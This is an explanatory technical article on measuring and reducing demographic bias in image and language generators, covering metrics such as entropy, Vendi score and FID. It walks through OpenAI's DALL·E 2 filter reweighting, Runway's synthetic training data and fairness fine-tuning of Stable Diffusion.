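# Reducing bias in deep learning systems, and whether it makes their outputs more diverse

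## What bias and diversity mean in a generative system, and how each is measured

Bias in a deep learning system is a consistent skew in which people the system depicts and how it depicts them. For example, an image generator might respond to "a photo of a doctor" with a man nine times in ten, or a language model might write less favorable job references for applicants from one country than for those from another. A deep learning system is a large neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the network reproduces the patterns in a huge collection of text or pictures, including any skew. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier work and reports that image generators' outputs are often more skewed than their training data. Debiasing means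 trying to correct such skews.

Whether debiasing makes outputs more diverse depends a good deal on what "diverse" means. Group balance is how closely the shares of groups (by gender, race, age and so on) in a set of outputs match a chosen target distribution. Within-group diversity is how much the outputs showing one group differ from each other in pose, age, dress, setting or role. Overall output diversity is how much a model's outputs for one prompt differ from each other in any respect. Researchers have not settled on one usage, so a reported gain in diversity can mean different things in different papers. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) mentions earlier work by Mitchell and others that keeps "diversity" for socially relevant attributes and calls variety in everything else "heterogeneity", but the paper itself uses "diversity" for the latter.

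### How the models produce an output

A diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, makes pictures by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to pictures, from a little to enough to hide the picture completely, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure random noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts part of it, and repeats until the image is clean. The network receives the prompt at each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the model in effect draws samples from a probability distribution over images.

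Most such generators also use guidance, an extra push at each step towards images that fit the prompt. In the version that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy image, c the prompt, ε the predicted noise and w the guidance scale. With w at zero the prompt has only its ordinary influence. As w grows, pictures that match the prompt unmistakably gain weight at the expense of less typical ones. Ho and Salimans present this openly as a trade: each single image gets better and the set of images gets less varied. (Changing the scale also shifts the shares of groups, as Kim and colleagues found.)

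A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) represents the possible texts as a tree, in which each node is a piece of text and each branch is a possible next token. A complete answer is one path through the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along that path.

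A model can be badly skewed even when every output looks fine. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, for a love story about a nurse without specifying the nurse's gender. The stories defaulted to a woman in a heterosexual relationship. A love story about a female nurse is unobjectionable by itself, so the skew appears only across many samples. It was strong enough that some stories opened with a nurse and "his partner" but still made the nurse a woman.

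Kim and colleagues put the general idea in one line. If Q(a | y) is the share of group a among a model's outputs for prompt y, and T(a | y) is the target share, then

Bias(a | y) = Q(a | y) − T(a | y)

Nobody can estimate Q from a single picture, or reliably from ten. A generator that draws men and women with equal probability will still produce eight or more of one gender in about 11% of batches of ten. With 400 pictures, the standard error of the measured share is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large skew but not a small one.

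### Three aims under one name

Most work on debiasing aims for balance, invariance or fidelity. A method can easily achieve one of these without the others, and improving one can make another worse.

Balance means that groups appear in the target shares when the prompt leaves the matter open. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, a paper on language models, state it for a prompt x that contains a stereotype cue such as "doctor":

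P(d | x) ≈ P(d′ | x) for all groups d and d′

This is the bias formula above with equal shares as the target. Kim and colleagues also allow the shares in the training data as a target, and someone else might prefer the shares in the workforce. The same model can be fair under one target and biased under another, and we can't settle which target is right by measuring.

Invariance means that the answer stays the same when only the group named in the prompt changes. Lin and colleagues write g(d) for a prompt with the group d inserted, and require

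P(y | g(d)) ≈ P(y | g(d′)) for all groups d and d′

where y now stands for the output. A model that meets the condition continues "Her mother was very ..." and "His father was very ..." with the same words at the same rates. It is the natural demand to make of a system that assesses loan applications or writes references. As a universal rule it seems too strong, since a question about cancer screening ought to get different answers for men and women, and the condition as written has no exception for such cases.

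Fidelity applies when the prompt or its context determines who should appear. A portrait of Queen Victoria, for example, should show a white woman, so an image that changes her gender or race is inaccurate.

Of these aims, only balance requires variety. Invariance compares the outputs for one prompt with the outputs for another, so a model that wrote the same sentence about everybody would satisfy it perfectly. Lin and colleagues observe that a network that has lost all its abilities, and produces random output for every group, also shows minimal bias. Fidelity restricts what the model can produce. Even balance requires variety in only one attribute, and it produces that variety only if the system samples from its probabilities. A program that always picks the most likely next word turns a nearly even split of 51 to 49 into 100 to 0.

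The conflict between aims appears in tests that Lin and colleagues ran on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. In open questions, the context does not settle the answer and the model should choose "unknown"; in settled questions, the context states the answer. The language model Llama 3.1 got 54.5% of the open questions and 91.2% of the settled ones right. Self-debiasing, a technique that has the model look for bias in its first answer and then answer again, raised accuracy on the open questions to 87.7% but lowered it on the settled ones to 73.0%. The model had become more likely to answer "unknown" even when the context stated the answer. The better variant of the neuron-level method that Lin and colleagues propose reduced accuracy on the settled questions much less, to 89.0%, but raised it on the open ones only to 74.5%.

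A model can also score well on balance even though debiasing has damaged it. On WinoBias, a test in which the model fills in "he" or "she" in sentences about people at work, the smaller Llama 3.2 chose the stereotyped option 95.7% of the time. An older method for suppressing biased neurons made the model choose the two options almost equally often (43.2% and 43.4%), but in the remaining 13.4% of cases it chose some other word.

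### Where a developer can step in

Developers can intervene at stages ranging from the data to the finished product, and users can see very little of most of them.

| Place | What the developer changes | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts or pictures go in, and how often | Nothing in the output itself; for some open models, the data set |
| Training objective | What training rewards, including later fine-tuning for fairness or for people's preferences | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
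| Sampling | The guidance, the encoded prompt or the network's internal signals during generation | The guidance scale, if the tool has a setting for it |
| Layer around the model | The system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the user's message) and prompt rewriting (edits to the request before the generator receives it) | Often only the result |
| Application | The ranking and filtering of finished candidates | The list that remains, without the items that dropped out |

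Kim and colleagues sort existing methods for reducing bias in diffusion models into those that act in training and those that add a group attribute during generation. The training methods leave the user's prompt unchanged. Adding an attribute avoids retraining, but it risks visual flaws and changes to parts of the picture unrelated to the group. Lin and colleagues' method also acts during generation. It finds the neurons just before the network's last layer that contribute most to skewed predictions and holds them at a constant value.

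The layer around the model causes the most trouble for anyone studying these products from outside. A commercial image generator combines a network with data filters, safety filters, text encoders and prompt edits, and it is hard to tell which part produced a given effect. For this reason, *Stable Bias*, an audit of image generators by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, refers to text-to-image "systems" rather than models. The researchers were reasonably confident that they had missed no major factor in the openly released Stable Diffusion. With OpenAI's DALL·E 2, available only through a paid API, they could not check for hidden edits to their prompts, or even confirm that they were using the same model from one day to the next. A bias measurement for a closed product therefore describes the whole system as it was on the day of the test.

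### The measures

For group balance the simplest measure is entropy, which describes how evenly outputs spread over categories. If pᵢ is the share of category i,

H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits. A set with only men has an entropy of 0, a set with nine men to one woman 0.47, and an even split 1. Four equally common groups give 2 bits. Lin and colleagues use entropy to find words that trigger stereotypes. They put each word into template sentences, record the model's probability for each group, and rank the words from lowest entropy to highest. For gender, the adjectives that skewed Llama 3.1's probabilities most were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

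Entropy contains no target. Discrepancy, which papers often write as FD, does. It is the straight-line distance between the target shares p̄ and the measured shares p̂:

FD = √ Σ (p̄ᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

The discrepancy is zero when the output matches the target perfectly. With two groups and an even target, a nine-to-one split gives 0.57, and a set with only one group gives the maximum, 0.71. The difference between discrepancy and entropy matters when the target is uneven. If the target is 80% women and the model produces 80% men, the entropy is 0.72 bits, the same as for a perfect match, but the discrepancy is 0.85.

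Both numbers depend only on group labels, so they cannot register whether the pictures behind the labels resemble each other. That is the job of the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct items in a set. Friedman and Dieng start from a similarity function k, which gives 1 for two identical items and 0 for two that have nothing in common. For n items they fill an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair, divide it by n, and compute the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set's variation spreads over independent directions. The score is

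VS = exp( − Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two items have anything in common, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. The score doesn't require a reference set. It also doesn't measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it with a measure that does.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, does need a reference set. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed it for image generators. A standard image-recognition network turns every real and every generated picture into a list of numbers, its features. The evaluator then computes the mean m and the covariance Σ (how the features vary together) for each set, and combines them:

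FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Many papers on debiasing report FID to show that image quality survived, but it is weak evidence of that. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) notes that FID combines realism and variety into one number, that its value depends on how many images are used (sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two models), that details such as resizing and JPEG compression can change it, and that it can disagree with human judges. Because the formula measures distance from a reference set, debiasing can itself make FID worse. If the reference photographs of doctors show mostly men, a generator that moves to an even split moves away from the reference, which can raise its FID.

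The Vendi score can rise because a data set covers more categories, because items are spread more evenly over them, or because the categories differ more from each other, and the score alone doesn't show which of these changed. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures of this general type on series of text data sets in which only one of these properties changed at a time. No measure responded to just one. The Vendi score was among the better measures, with an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order of diversity on real text, while the best measure reached 0.88. Results also depended on the embedding, the network that turns each text into numbers for comparison. An embedding that captures writing style was no use for detecting variety of meaning.

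### Ten portraits

A set of images can be varied without being balanced. For example, ten portraits of ten clearly different men have a gender entropy of 0 bits and a discrepancy from an even gender split of 0.71, the worst possible value. If the similarity function gives 0 for any two of the portraits, their Vendi score is 10, the best possible for ten images.

If we replace them with five copies of one man's portrait and five copies of a portrait of one woman who does not resemble him, gender balance goes from worst to perfect, with gender entropy rising to 1 bit and the discrepancy dropping to zero. But overall output diversity falls by four fifths, because the eigenvalues are now ½, ½ and eight zeros, which gives a Vendi score of 2.

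Friedman and Dieng prove a rule that explains the result. When items from different groups have no similarity at all, the score of the whole set is

VS = exp(H) × VS₁^p₁ × VS₂^p₂ × ...

with H here in natural-log units, p₁ and p₂ the groups' shares, and VS₁ and VS₂ the scores within each group. An even split between two groups contributes a factor of 2. The all-male set scores 1 × 10. The set of copies scores 2 × 1. Five different men and five different women would score 2 × 5, which is 10 again, so under this similarity function perfect balance adds nothing to a set that was already as varied as it could be.

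That last result depends on the similarity function. Suppose two different people of the same gender count as half alike, and people of different genders as wholly unlike. Ten different men then score about 5.3, while five men and five women score about 6.8. Whether better balance raises the score therefore depends partly on what the evaluator chose in advance to count as similar.

The set of copies is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. Heusel and colleagues describe it in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator, where the outputs lose the variety of the real data and keep only a few prototypes. Milder cases are easy to miss if you only count the categories a model covers. Friedman and Dieng found that GANs that covered every category in a labelled data set could still be less diverse than the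 data, because they lost variety within the categories.

### The trouble with group labels

Entropy and discrepancy need a group label for every output, and with thousands of pictures the labels nearly always come from a classifier, which is another neural network. Even an accurate classifier can cause substantial error in the measured group shares, though researchers long assumed the error would be negligible. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had crowd workers label about 9,000 pictures from each of two GANs and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared the classifiers' shares with the workers'. For the GANs, the smallest error was 4.98% of the true share, from a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy, and the largest was 17%.

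The arithmetic is simple. If a classifier recognises women correctly with probability α₀ and men with probability α₁, and the true share of women is p, the measured share will on average be

p̂ = p · α₀ + (1 − p) · (1 − α₁)

Take a classifier that is right about 95% of women and 99% of men, 97% on average, and a generator that produces 70% women. The measured share is 66.8%. Anyone who knows the two accuracies can solve the equation for p and undo the error:

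p = (p̂ − 1 + α₁) / (α₀ − 1 + α₁)

With this correction, Teo and colleagues cut the 4.98% error to 0.62%. Published methods for making GANs fairer had reported relative improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, the last from Teo's own earlier work, and all three are smaller than the uncorrected measurement error. A shift from 90% men to 50% is too large for that error to explain, but a gain of a point or two is probably not worth reporting without the correction.

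No correction can fix problems with the categories themselves. Teo and colleagues used two genders because the available data sets had only two, so a generator that never depicts a non-binary person can still get a perfect bias score of zero. Luccioni and colleagues point out that the people in generated pictures do not exist, so they have no gender or ethnicity for a classifier to get right, only features that viewers read as signs of one. Even what Teo and colleagues treat as the true share is a count of how the faces looked to the crowd workers they hired.

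## Changing the training data: DALL·E 2 and Runway

One way to reduce a generator's skew is to change its training data, but how well that can work depends on how much of the skew comes from the data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They labelled the perceived gender of about 200 million people and found 42% men and 35% women, with the rest mostly unclear. For words such as "sailor" and "client", they then compared the share of women in the captioned pictures with the share in pictures Stable Diffusion made for the same word. A straight-line fit from the data explained about 64% of the variation in the model's gender skew.

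So the data matter a great deal, but this number measures only how well they predict which words lean towards men or women. It doesn't measure whether the model also exaggerates those leanings, because doubling all of them would leave the fit just as good. Some skew also comes from other parts of the system. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) points to CLIP, a separately trained network that matches images with text. Many generators use CLIP to interpret the prompt, and it has biases of its own.

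### A safety filter that removed women

Before training DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images, OpenAI filtered out pictures of graphic violence and sex. OpenAI said in a 2022 post that it set the filters to catch nearly all such images, even if they also removed many acceptable ones, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed roughly 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not violate the content policy.

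To check the filters, OpenAI trained GLIDE, DALL·E 2's predecessor, twice with the same settings, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The data may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, even if both appear equally often overall, and the filters may be biased. Either way, a filter for sexual images would delete more images of women. OpenAI used captions to test this quickly across the whole data set, and found that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%.

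Those percentages imply only a small shift in the balance between the two words. If they had started out equally common, "woman" would still make up about 48% of the total after filtering. That seems too small a change to turn a majority of men into almost only men. The filter may have removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture, perhaps women in offices, or the model may have amplified a small change. OpenAI published no counts for "a ceo", so it is hard to say more.

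### Weights that undo the filter

The fix changes how much each remaining image counts in training. OpenAI illustrates it with a data set of half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, which leaves two cats for every dog. Training reduces a loss, which measures how badly the model does on each image. Doubling the loss for every dog image has the same effect as including each one twice, which restores the even split.

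With real data nobody has a list of the affected categories, so the weights have to come from somewhere else. Let U(x) be the probability of image x in the unfiltered data, F(x) its probability in the filtered data, and ℓ(x) the loss. The average loss over the unfiltered data is

Σ U(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ F(x) · [U(x) / F(x)] · ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the filtered data in which each image has the weight U(x)/F(x). A model trained on filtered images with these weights therefore aims at the unfiltered distribution. (This fails for any kind of picture that the filter removed completely, since no weight can bring back what isn't there.)

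We can't calculate U or F for photographs, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. It receives equal numbers of images from the two data sets and learns to guess which set each one came from. The best possible guess for the probability that x came from the unfiltered data is

p(x) = U(x) / (U(x) + F(x))

and rearranging gives

p(x) / (1 − p(x)) = U(x) / F(x)

An image with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. In the pet example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so p is 0.6 and the weight is 1.5. For cats, p is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, as in the repair by hand.

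The classifier must not be too good, however. The filter deletes pictures according to a rule rather than at random, and OpenAI worried that a powerful classifier would learn this rule exactly. That would ruin the method. If the filter keeps a share s of all images, then F(x) = U(x)/s for every image it keeps, so all of them get the same weight, s. In the example, cats and dogs would both get a weight of 0.375, and there would still be two cats for every dog.

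The method needs a classifier that can recognise broad kinds of picture but cannot predict with confidence whether the filter would delete any particular one. OpenAI used a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, on top of a small CLIP model.

Overconfidence is a related danger. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*, demonstrated it with points in two clusters, split nine to one in the biased data and evenly in the target data. The correct weights are 5 for the rare cluster and 0.56 for the common one, but the trained classifier tended towards extreme values. Diffusion training already adds noise, which blurs the two distributions together and makes the ratio between them easier to estimate. They therefore trained the classifier on noisy points and gave each noise level its own weights. This reduced the total estimation error to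 39.1% of the error with fixed weights.

### What the weights restored

OpenAI fine-tuned its filtered model with the weights, and the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the problem. As a broader check, the company recounted the caption words, multiplying each occurrence by its image's weight. The changes for "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% either way. This is good evidence that the weights rebalanced the training data, but it doesn't measure how often women and men appear in the model's pictures, and OpenAI calls it a proxy.

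The larger limitation is that the method is designed to match the distribution of the unfiltered data, and a model trained on those data already generated more images of male CEOs than female ones. Even a perfect correction would restore that skew. OpenAI said explicitly that the bias in the original data was outside the scope of the work. It tried to vary the people in DALL·E 2's pictures with a separate system-level technique, which it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

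The formula also allows a more ambitious target. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the weighting idea, aimed for balance. It combined a large biased data set with a smaller reference set that had the desired mix, then weighted the biased images towards the reference set. The method requires only a label for which set each image came from, not labels for anyone's gender or race.

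In the main test, on celebrity photographs, the biased set was 90% women and the reference set was half women and half men. A GAN trained with the weights produced 52 women and 48 men in a sample of 100. Averaged over reference sets of different sizes, the weights reduced the discrepancy by 49.3% compared with counting every image equally. When the biased set was 80% women, the reduction was 23.9%. Training on the reference set alone did not produce recognisable faces.

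Choi and colleagues also noticed that as the groups became more balanced, other features of the images varied less, because the model learned the additional men from a small number of photographs. They don't report how large the decrease was, but the reasoning seems sound, since a weight of 4 makes one man's photograph count four times without adding three more men. Better balance between groups can therefore come with less diversity within them, and OpenAI's weights carry the same risk for the kinds of picture its filter had reduced most.

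### Looser filters in DALL·E 3

Developers can also filter less, rather than use weighting to correct for a filter's effects afterwards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for the next version of the generator, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful images. OpenAI reported that this enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but gave no figures for either effect.

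DALL·E 3's default pictures still leaned towards people who looked White, young and, this time, female. The filter change may have contributed to the larger share of women, but other parts of the system changed too. Loosening a filter for sexual images was unlikely to have much effect on the race or age of the people shown.

Researchers who study filtering don't always check for this side effect. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on data with between 0% and 9.6% unsafe images. Removing every image their classifier flagged lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 26.4% to 16.6%, without measurably worsening FID or scores for prompt matching and human preference. None of those scores measures who appears in the pictures, so they are a poor way to check for the problem OpenAI found.

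### Removing near-duplicates

OpenAI deleted far more data for a different reason. Its earlier models sometimes copied training images. When OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 prompts from the training data, it found a few hundred copies. Almost all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data, such as the same clock showing different times.

Checking every pair of images for duplicates would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. On a sample of the data, one sorting found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and five different sortings together found 97%. The procedure removed almost a quarter of the data set. A model trained on the remaining images produced no copies for the same 50,000 prompts, even when the company searched the entire training set for matches. Human evaluators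 also slightly preferred its pictures.

A model that copies fewer of its training images produces more original pictures, but not necessarily more varied ones. OpenAI did not report how much the new model's outputs differed from each other, or whether deduplication had changed the share of each demographic group.

Removing near-duplicate pictures from training data can change a model's biases. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M before and after an existing method removed half of it as near-duplicates. For each of several roles, such as occupations, it measured the gap between genders in how well the models recognised people in that role. The largest gap grew from 0.303 to 0.346 after the removal. The paper's alternative method, which favours the groups least represented so far when choosing which picture to keep from each set of near-duplicates,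 brought that gap down to 0.298. But it widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people from 0.063 to 0.075. CLIP models match pictures with text rather than generate pictures, so the effect on a generator could be different.

### Runway's synthetic people

Runway, a company that makes image and video generators, added new pictures instead of adjusting the old ones. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues, 2023) built prompts from a template with slots for camera shot, age group, ethnicity, gender, profession, clothing and location. The template covered 57 ethnicities and 170 professions, and allowed more than a million combinations. The researchers used about 89,000 prompts. GPT-3.5 added details of setting and camera position, and the generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) then made a picture for each prompt.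 Men and women appeared about equally often, but only 596 prompts asked for a non-binary person.

They then fine-tuned two generators, SDXL itself and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, on these pictures. They used two versions of the training captions, one that named the person's ethnicity and gender and one that didn't. Captions without these details pair the plain word "doctor" with doctors of different ethnicities and genders, an association the models lack.

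For the test, each model made ten pictures for each of 340 prompts that mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender. Another network, BLIP-2, labelled the people in the pictures. The main measure was the less common group's share divided by the favoured group's share, and a result of 0.8 or more counted as fair.

| Model | Light / medium / dark skin | Dark-to-light ratio | Women | Women-to-men ratio |
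|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 81% / 2% / 18% | 0.22 | 31% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned, groups in captions | 57% / 12% / 32% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned, groups left out | 61% / 21% / 18% | 0.29 | 61% | 1.57 |
| SDXL, original | 91% / 1% / 8% | 0.08 | 32% | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned, groups in captions | 85% / 2% / 14% | 0.16 | 31% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned, groups left out | 74% / 14% / 12% | 0.16 | 38% | 0.61 |

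The headline gains are 150% for skin tone (from 0.22 to 0.55) and 97.7% for gender (from 0.45 to 0.89), both from the most successful combination of model and captions. The gender result is strong, with the discrepancy from an even split falling from 0.27 to 0.04. The skin tone result still misses the paper's own threshold by a wide margin, and SDXL improved much less.

The threshold is also one-sided. Stable Diffusion 1.5 with groups left out of the captions scored 1.57, above 0.8, but it had moved from too few women to too few men. The same ratio calculated for men is 0.64, which would fail.

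A smaller and better balanced training set worked better for skin tone. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on 35,600 pictures divided equally between light, medium and dark skin, 39% of its outputs showed light skin, 26% medium and 34% dark. This raised the entropy of the outputs' skin tones from 0.80 bits to 1.56, close to the maximum of 1.58. When it was trained on 11,900 pictures of dark-skinned people only, 81% of its outputs showed dark skin. When it was trained on the same number of pictures of medium-skinned people only, 66% of its outputs still showed light skin and 32% showed medium skin, so the model does not simply reproduce the mix in its training data.

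The skin tone labels are often wrong. When Esposito and colleagues checked 750 pictures by hand, they found that BLIP-2 had labeled gender correctly 99.9% of the time but skin tone only 63.4% of the time. BLIP-2 also sorted the pictures for the balanced training set, so the same errors affect both the training and the test. This makes the exact shares unreliable, though the direction of the change is believable.

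### Variety beyond the group counts

Apart from group balance, Esposito and colleagues measured only quality, not the diversity of outputs within groups or overall. People preferred the fine-tuned model's faces in 64.1% of comparisons and found its pictures more realistic in 55.1%. A score for how well pictures match their prompts hardly changed.

The training data could have made the models' outputs more varied or less. The prompts covered a range of ages, settings and camera positions, which should increase variety. But all the pictures came from one generator, and the fine-tuned models inherited some of its faults, including a waxy finish. The researchers also present more centred subjects as an improvement in quality, which suggests less variety in composition. The template offered only two kinds of clothing, work clothes and "ethnic clothes", which could replace one stereotype with another.

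Counting the men and women in the pictures would not reveal such a stereotype. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of pictures in which the generator depicts the requested gender correctly, but the man does the job while the woman poses for the camera. Half the pictures in such a set could show women, which would give a discrepancy of zero.

In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary Stable Diffusion often fails to preserve the distribution of the original data. They fine-tuned the generator on real examples of each group, trained classifiers on balanced sets of its images, and finished the training on real data. On average, this worked better than using images from the unmodified generator, and it began to outperform established debiasing methods as the bias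 in the data became more severe. The study tested classifiers, but its results suggest that the value of a balanced synthetic set depends on how well the generator depicts each group.

Few people can use any of these methods. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) points out that they require access to the training data or the model's parameters, and often expensive fine-tuning, which makes them hard to apply to a closed model or one already in use.

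## Fine-tuning an image model towards a chosen mix of people

Balanced training pictures do not guarantee balanced outputs. Runway's researchers fine-tuned their models on pictures of about as many women as men, but the share of women in the outputs still ranged from 31% to 61%. A more direct approach is to make the target shares the training objective, so that training corrects the model until its own pictures match them. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, and reported side effects as well as successes.

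Training repeats a short cycle thousands of times. The model makes a batch of pictures for a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a nurse, a person". A classifier estimates the gender or race of the largest face in each picture, and a matching rule gives each picture a target label. The program then adjusts the model so that its pictures better match those labels.

### Deciding which pictures should change

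Suppose the target is half women and half men, and eight of ten pictures show men. The batch has too many men, but no single picture is wrong. Shen and colleagues change the pictures that need the least change. In effect, they draw ten labels by coin flip, then match them to the ten pictures so that the total distance between the labels and the classifier's probabilities is as small as possible. Mathematicians call this kind of matching optimal transport. Averaging over many draws gives each picture a probability that its label should be "woman".

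With two groups the average is easy to work out. If a draw contains W labels for "woman", the cheapest matching gives them to the W pictures with the highest predicted probability of showing a woman. The picture in rank r therefore gets that label whenever W is at least r. For a batch of eight men and two women, this gives:

| Rank, from most to least likely to show a woman | Probability of the label "woman" | Effect of the loss |
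|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the two women) | 99.9%, 98.9% | Keeps them women |
| 3 and 4 | 94.5%, 82.8% | Pushes these two men towards women |
| 5 and 6 | 62.3%, 37.7% | None |
| 7 to 10 | 17.2%, 5.5%, 1.1%, 0.1% | Keeps them men |

Ranks 5 and 6 drop out because the method ignores any picture whose more likely label has a probability below a threshold, 0.8 in the gender experiment. The alignment loss is

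L = (1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ 0.8] · (−ln hᵢ)

Here N is the number of pictures, cᵢ is the probability of picture i's more likely label, and hᵢ is the classifier's probability that the picture matches that label. The square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier gives the two women a 0.95 probability each of being women, the men in ranks 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the last four men 0.02 each. The loss is then 0.41, and more than 95% of it comes from the men in ranks 3 and 4.

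Random draws also allow for chance variation. A balanced generator will often produce six men and four women in ten images, and the loss then doesn't push the model to change anyone's gender. With a fixed target of five and five, the loss would push the model to turn one of the men into a woman every time this happened.

### Holding the rest of the picture still

With this loss alone, the model could change anything in the picture that affected the classifier's output. Shen and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model, which generates a matching picture from the same starting noise each time. A second loss penalises differences between the two pictures, as measured by CLIP and another image network called DINO. To keep the generated faces realistic, a third loss compares each one with the most similar face in a collection of real faces.

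The weight of the second loss depends on whether the gender needs to change. If the original picture already shows the target gender, the weight is 8. If not, it is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face. Lowering the weight makes sense for the face, which has to change, but the backgrounds of these pictures also get only a fifth of the usual protection.

### Why the exact gradient explodes

Adjusting the model requires the gradient, which gives, for each trainable number, how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. The loss depends on the finished picture. To make a picture, the generator runs the same network about 20 times, each time on the result of the previous run. A small change to the network alters the first step's output, which alters the second step's input, and so on. Computing the exact gradient involves multiplying these effects together. If each step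 made a change 50% larger, a change in the first step's output would be more than 2,000 times larger after 19 further steps.

The earliest and noisiest steps therefore dominate the gradient, and its value varies greatly. When Shen and colleagues used the exact gradient on a simple test task, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds.

Their adjusted gradient treats the half-finished picture at the start of each step as given, counts only the network's direct effect on that step, and gives every step equal weight. It is therefore no longer the true gradient of the loss, and following it isn't guaranteed to help. In practice, the loss on the test task did fall, and the equal weights made training more stable.

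### Results for gender and race

Shen and colleagues mostly fine-tuned the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers, and left the image network unchanged. They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others, using different classifiers for testing than for training. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups and then over occupations.

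| Treatment | Gender bias | Race bias | People aged about 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 20.2% |
| Gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 | not reported |
| Race only | 0.74 | 0.12 | not reported |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 14.7% |
| Gender, race and age | 0.15 | 0.09 | 24.8% |

A gender score of 0.67 means that the more common gender made up 83.5% of an occupation's pictures on average. Fine-tuning for gender alone reduced that to 61.5%, and fine-tuning for gender and race together reduced it to 58%. The 58% figure is closer to balance than it looks, because with 60 pictures per occupation, a perfectly balanced generator would still average about 55% by chance (a score of about 0.10).

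With four groups, the race score cannot exceed 0.5, so the original model's 0.42 was close to the maximum. One group with 88% of the pictures and three with 4% each would produce that score. The score of 0.09 after joint treatment corresponds to about 38% for the largest group and just over 20% for each of the others. Because the classifiers had trouble with some categories, Shen and colleagues put White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into a single group. A model that never drew a Middle Eastern person could therefore still get a perfect score.

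Most of the gender skew in these portraits can be corrected through the model's input alone. Instead of fine-tuning the text encoder, Shen and colleagues also tried training only five soft tokens, which are strings of numbers placed in front of the prompt that work like words but don't correspond to any real ones. This reduced gender bias to 0.24, almost as low as fine-tuning the encoder did, though that is a much larger change.

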